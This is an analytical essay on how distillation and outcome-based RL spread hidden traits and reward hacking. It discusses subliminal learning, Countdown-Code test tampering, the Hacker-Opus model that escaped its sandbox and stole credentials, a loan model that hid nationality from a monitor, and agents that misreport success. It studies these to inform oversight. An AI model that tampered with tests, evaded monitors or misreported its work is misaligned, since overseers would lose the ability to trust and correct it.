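In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They threw out every continuation that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes said cats, although its training data never mentioned them. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same weights.

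A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose the student has the original weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is a small change that produces the trait. For any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step changes the student's weights by εJᵀJδ, where ε is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

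δ · εJᵀJδ = ε‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. A small step towards the teacher's answers about numbers therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. If the student starts from other weights, δ no longer leads to the trait in the student's network, and the argument fails. It covers a trait that comes from instructions, like the obsession with cats, only by analogy.

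The calculation also guarantees only the direction of the step, and the effect can be small. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used LoRA and varied the rank, which sets the size of the added matrices. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without the system prompt used in training, the rate at rank 32 fell from 50% to 13%.

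Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for behavior to spread. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not apply to OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect.

Iterated amplification usually meets the condition of shared weights, since A⁺ can start as a copy of A. If R also starts from A, hidden traits could pass from R to A⁺ through good calendar programs. An overseer could reduce this risk by starting R from an unrelated model. But with outcome training, whatever the tests don't check depends on the starting model, which is a reason to start R from a model the overseer already trusts. Starting from a trusted model seems more important than starting from an unrelated one to the extent that Nief and colleagues are right, at least if distillation trains all the weights.

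The problem extends beyond favorite animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on records of an agent's actions can inherit its unsafe behavior even after safety measures are applied to the training data. Distillation can also spread good behavior. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its pretraining to teach an ordinary model of the same size. On-policy distillation transferred much of the teacher's resistance to attacks. Training on text the teacher wrote worked less well and could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

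### Imitating a teacher that cheats

Distillation can also pass on exploits that are visible in the data. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of harmless exploits in small tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models learned to exploit other scorers, and GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down. The training was supervised and used no reward, and the examples didn't include this wider misbehavior. An exact copy of the teacher would have cheated only where the teacher did, but a real network generalizes from the examples it is trained on.

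Models may learn to exploit scorers even without examples. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit scorers but didn't demonstrate it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The models' exploitation of scorers then increased or decreased, depending on the documents.

Taylor and colleagues filled their dataset with exploits on purpose, whereas a teacher in real distillation would probably cheat only occasionally. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies that case and is the closest comparison so far of imitation and outcome training on a flawed scorer. The model must combine several numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that tests the solution, and it can edit both. It can therefore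 cheat by making the test always pass, or by changing the target to something it can reach. A separate program checks whether the model solved the original problem, but the result doesn't affect the reward.

The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 190 of these, or 1.2%, were exploits. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under different combinations of training.

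| Training | Exploits afterwards |
|---|---|
| RL on test results alone | Did not learn to exploit |
| Imitation of o4-mini, including the 1.2% | Near zero |
| The same imitation, then RL | 96% |
| Imitation with the exploits removed, then RL | Near zero |

The problem in this model required both kinds of training. Imitation introduced exploiting as a rare behavior, and RL made it the usual response. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ended up exploiting most of the time, but a Llama model of the same size never did. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model exploited less than 20% of the time with the original data, but about 80% of the time when exploits made up at least 5% of a smaller dataset.

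RL can also discover an exploit on its own. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by RL alone learned to cheat. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, cheated in about 60% of its attempts. When it cheated, it always changed the problem, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated o4-mini nearly always disabled the test. Imitation thus affected both whether a model cheated and which exploit it used.

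These results are worse than the formula for KL-penalized RL would suggest. The exploit and a correct solution both passed the tests, so their relative odds on each problem should have stayed the same. Instead, the exploit displaced solutions that the model could have found. A likely reason is that only the exploit earned a reward on problems the model couldn't solve, and the model then used it on easier problems too. The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, where the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The model used a different exploit there, copying expected outputs from the tests it could see.

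An overseer that selects training examples only by test results will keep every exploit that passes. Khalifa and colleagues did this at first. When they removed the exploits before imitation, cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any remedy. Penalizing detected tampering during RL also worked fairly well. Telling the model not to edit the tests worked less well, because the strictest version of the instruction reduced honest solutions to zero.

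The experiment, which covers only small models and blatant single-turn exploits, suggests that delegation and distillation can be more dangerous together than separately. If R introduces a few exploits into Hᴬ's answers, A⁺ may copy them at a rate too low to notice, and the next delegated run that starts from A⁺ may make them common.

### A student that exploits its teacher

On-policy distillation can amplify a fault that the teacher's own answers don't show. The teacher scores what the student writes, and its scoring can have flaws that don't appear in its own writing. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model teach mathematics to a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, limiting each answer to about 8,000 tokens.

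Training raised the share of the student's answers that hit the limit from about 4% to 99.4%, and the share with severe repetition from about 4% to 38%. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so it also learned something useful.

Cui and colleagues found that the teacher had graded long, repetitive answers highly from the start. One likely reason is that a language model gives a high probability to a sentence that has already appeared several times, so each repeated token gets a good grade. The update graded each token separately, without counting its effect on the text that followed. Thinking Machines' description of this kind of objective as "unhackable" therefore doesn't fit this run.

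The method worked as intended when the teacher had been produced by running RL on the student's own starting model. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, without severe repetition. In the failed setting, ignoring answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by about three points. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes a more general remedy, which compares the teacher's overall grade for each answer with a measured result and discards the answers where they conflict. Here an outcome scorer protects distillation from a flawed teacher, whereas the usual worry is that the scorer is flawed.

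### Outcome training on flawed tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, provides stronger evidence that outcome training can introduce misbehavior. The researchers taught models about exploits, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained them by RL on coding tasks from the company's real training. RL made the models use the exploits, and they also misbehaved outside those tasks. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and sabotaged code for safety research.

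The teaching step makes this study resemble Countdown-Code, where models first learned to exploit through imitation and then did so habitually after RL. This study shows what can follow once RL rewards exploits, but it is weak evidence about how often models would find them during RL without being taught.

When the prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the models still learned to exploit but didn't develop the wider misbehavior. An overseer that commissions R could use this method, called inoculation prompting, by telling R during training that any way of passing the tests is allowed. In Countdown-Code, inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but it also made the model solve fewer problems early in training.

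Documents seem to be a poor substitute for such a prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploits as compatible with good behavior. It then trained them with RL on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by recognizing their inputs. The documents didn't prevent broader misalignment. A control group trained in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed.

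In a larger experiment at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments they knew were exploitable. They consider this training run a plausible stand-in for a normal one at a company that hadn't invested heavily in preventing exploits. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. In another test, it gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint that training started from never carried out an unauthorized attack.

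Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. Unlike the 2025 study, Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. They describe a model that pursues reward within the current task rather than a long-term plan against its users. But the misbehavior was hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests, so a team that checked R on everyday calendar questions could easily miss it. R might behave differently once it worked out that the overseer would rate its answer.

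Comparing a model before and after training shows that the training changed it, but doesn't separate the effect of rewarding exploits from the effect of any long RL run. Separating them requires a control like the patched environment in *Shallow Beliefs*. The researchers also chose their 80 environments because they were flawed, so the result doesn't show how badly a run with careful tests would turn out.

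Other training runs show milder signs of misbehavior. Researchers at OpenAI report that checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. *The Weakest Link* (2026) reports that small models trained by RL on final answers learn to reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. A common remedy combines outcome training with distillation by adding a KL penalty for departing from a teacher.

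### The same rewards with a shorter horizon

Most of these experiments change the data, the scorer and the starting model together. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) comes closest to testing the training target alone. It compares two kinds of RL with the same supervision. Ordinary RL also gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives each action credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. In a task with two steps and rewards r₁ and r₂, ordinary RL trains the first action to maximize r₁ + r₂, while MONA trains it to maximize only r₁.

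In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed.

Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests would both earn a grade of 0.9. If the model's code passes half of the thorough tests, the total reward is 1.4, and if it passes all of the trivial ones, the total is 1.9. Ordinary RL therefore favors trivial tests. MONA favors neither, because both sets earn 0.9 at the first step. In ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned more measured reward but produced code that did worse on thorough tests the model never saw.

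In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with more doubt. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model can without that information.

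In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet ordinary RL still produced summaries that hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality and that this tendency shaped what it learned in training. The monitor therefore may not have caused the concealment, even though one would expect a monitor's penalty to encourage it.

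Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version in which approval depends on results. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, instead of asking an overseer to judge it, and rewarded the summary according to the loan decision the copy made. The hidden use of nationality returned, because the model learned to influence the copy's decisions. This is the best evidence of a real difference between rewarding approval and rewarding outcomes. It also complicates Christiano's suggestion that an overseer look at an action's consequences before rating it, because the more the rating depends on the consequences, the more it acts like an outcome reward.

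MONA doesn't compare pure approval training with pure outcome training. In the programming experiment, both methods rewarded the final code by its test results. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also affected how the model wrote the tests.

MONA also can't prevent single-step exploits. The calendar program that recognizes the twelve test inputs is one, since R can write it without preparing anything earlier. MONA would help if R wrote its own tests or could change its testing environment before submitting a program, but R would still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

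The drawback of MONA's protection is that a model trained this way is unlikely to find the equivalent of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, because the risks it addresses are still limited and monitoring may be enough. An overseer that imposed MONA on R would likewise give up some of the unexpected solutions it hoped to get by delegating.

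### One scorer and two ways to optimize

An older experiment kept the scorer fixed and changed how the model was optimized. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against these imperfect copies. One method picked the best of n answers, and the other was RL. In both cases, the true score rose at first and later fell. With d = √KL, the curves were roughly

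best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. The first formula came from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for n up to 60,000.

RL moved the model much further in KL divergence for the same gain or the same damage. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare methods, so the KL column in the earlier three-output example can't be used to rank the methods by danger. When they compared the methods by their score from the imperfect reward model, the true scores looked much more alike, and RL's best true score was somewhat higher.

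This experiment supports the view that approval-based distillation and a delegated run differ mainly in degree when they use the same scorer. It is less informative about a difference between scorers, because every scorer was a learned reward model. The stand-in for human judgment was also a model, with flaws the experiment couldn't detect.

Later work extends the finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimizing against a scorer that learned from M comparisons. In their idealized model, the gain in true quality is at most about

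σ√(2 min{K, ln(pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K = ln(pM), further optimization can't help and may do harm.

If p is 1, then 10,000 comparisons justify a KL divergence of up to 9.2 nats, and a million justify up to 13.8. An overseer with a hundred times as many comparisons could therefore expect only about 22% more improvement. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it closely fitted the results for both best-of-n selection and reweighting answers by their scores. The law applies whether the overseer uses a learned scorer to train A⁺ or R. But a long delegated run is more likely to exceed the limit, unless someone keeps collecting comparisons during training.

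### Cheating rates of deployed models

Deployed models also cheat, and some cheat far more than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing test results for current models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

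The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run Faisal describes, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared cache, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Models with very different patterns of cheating can have the same average over scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others averages 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario.

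Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on security tasks and counts any action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

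We can't tell from any of these rates whether distillation or RL caused the misbehavior, because developers generally don't publish the full mix of training data, rewards and teachers. Companies often distill small, fast models from larger ones, which is some reason to suspect distillation in Gemini 3.8 Flash, but we can't tell from a model's name or price how the company trained it.

Open-weight models are better documented, but they don't let us separate the effects of RL from those of distillation either. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test, though Grok 4.7, a closed model, did worse, at 50.9%. Cui and colleagues list DeepSeek and the team behind Moonshot's Kimi models among the developers that use on-policy distillation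 in large-scale training, but these developers also use RL. No leading model learned by imitation alone, and even DeepSeek's distilled students had a teacher trained with RL.

Developers can also train cheating away after RL has introduced it, or fix the flawed environments before it appears. A low rate of cheating may reflect good repairs or careful tests rather than a safer training method. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI thinks that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially influence cheating, and that capability alone doesn't explain it. The choice of training method therefore matters, but AISI's view doesn't identify which method is responsible.

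The same model can also cheat at very different rates in different circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. In one, the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. No training took place between these conditions, so the whole difference came from what the agents had seen.

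This matters for iterated amplification because Hᴬ is a team of agents that see each other's work. If R submits an exploit, other copies may imitate it before distillation begins. Rejecting the exploit might not be enough, since Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. A careful overseer would have to remove the exploit from the team's shared record and from the data it uses to train A⁺.
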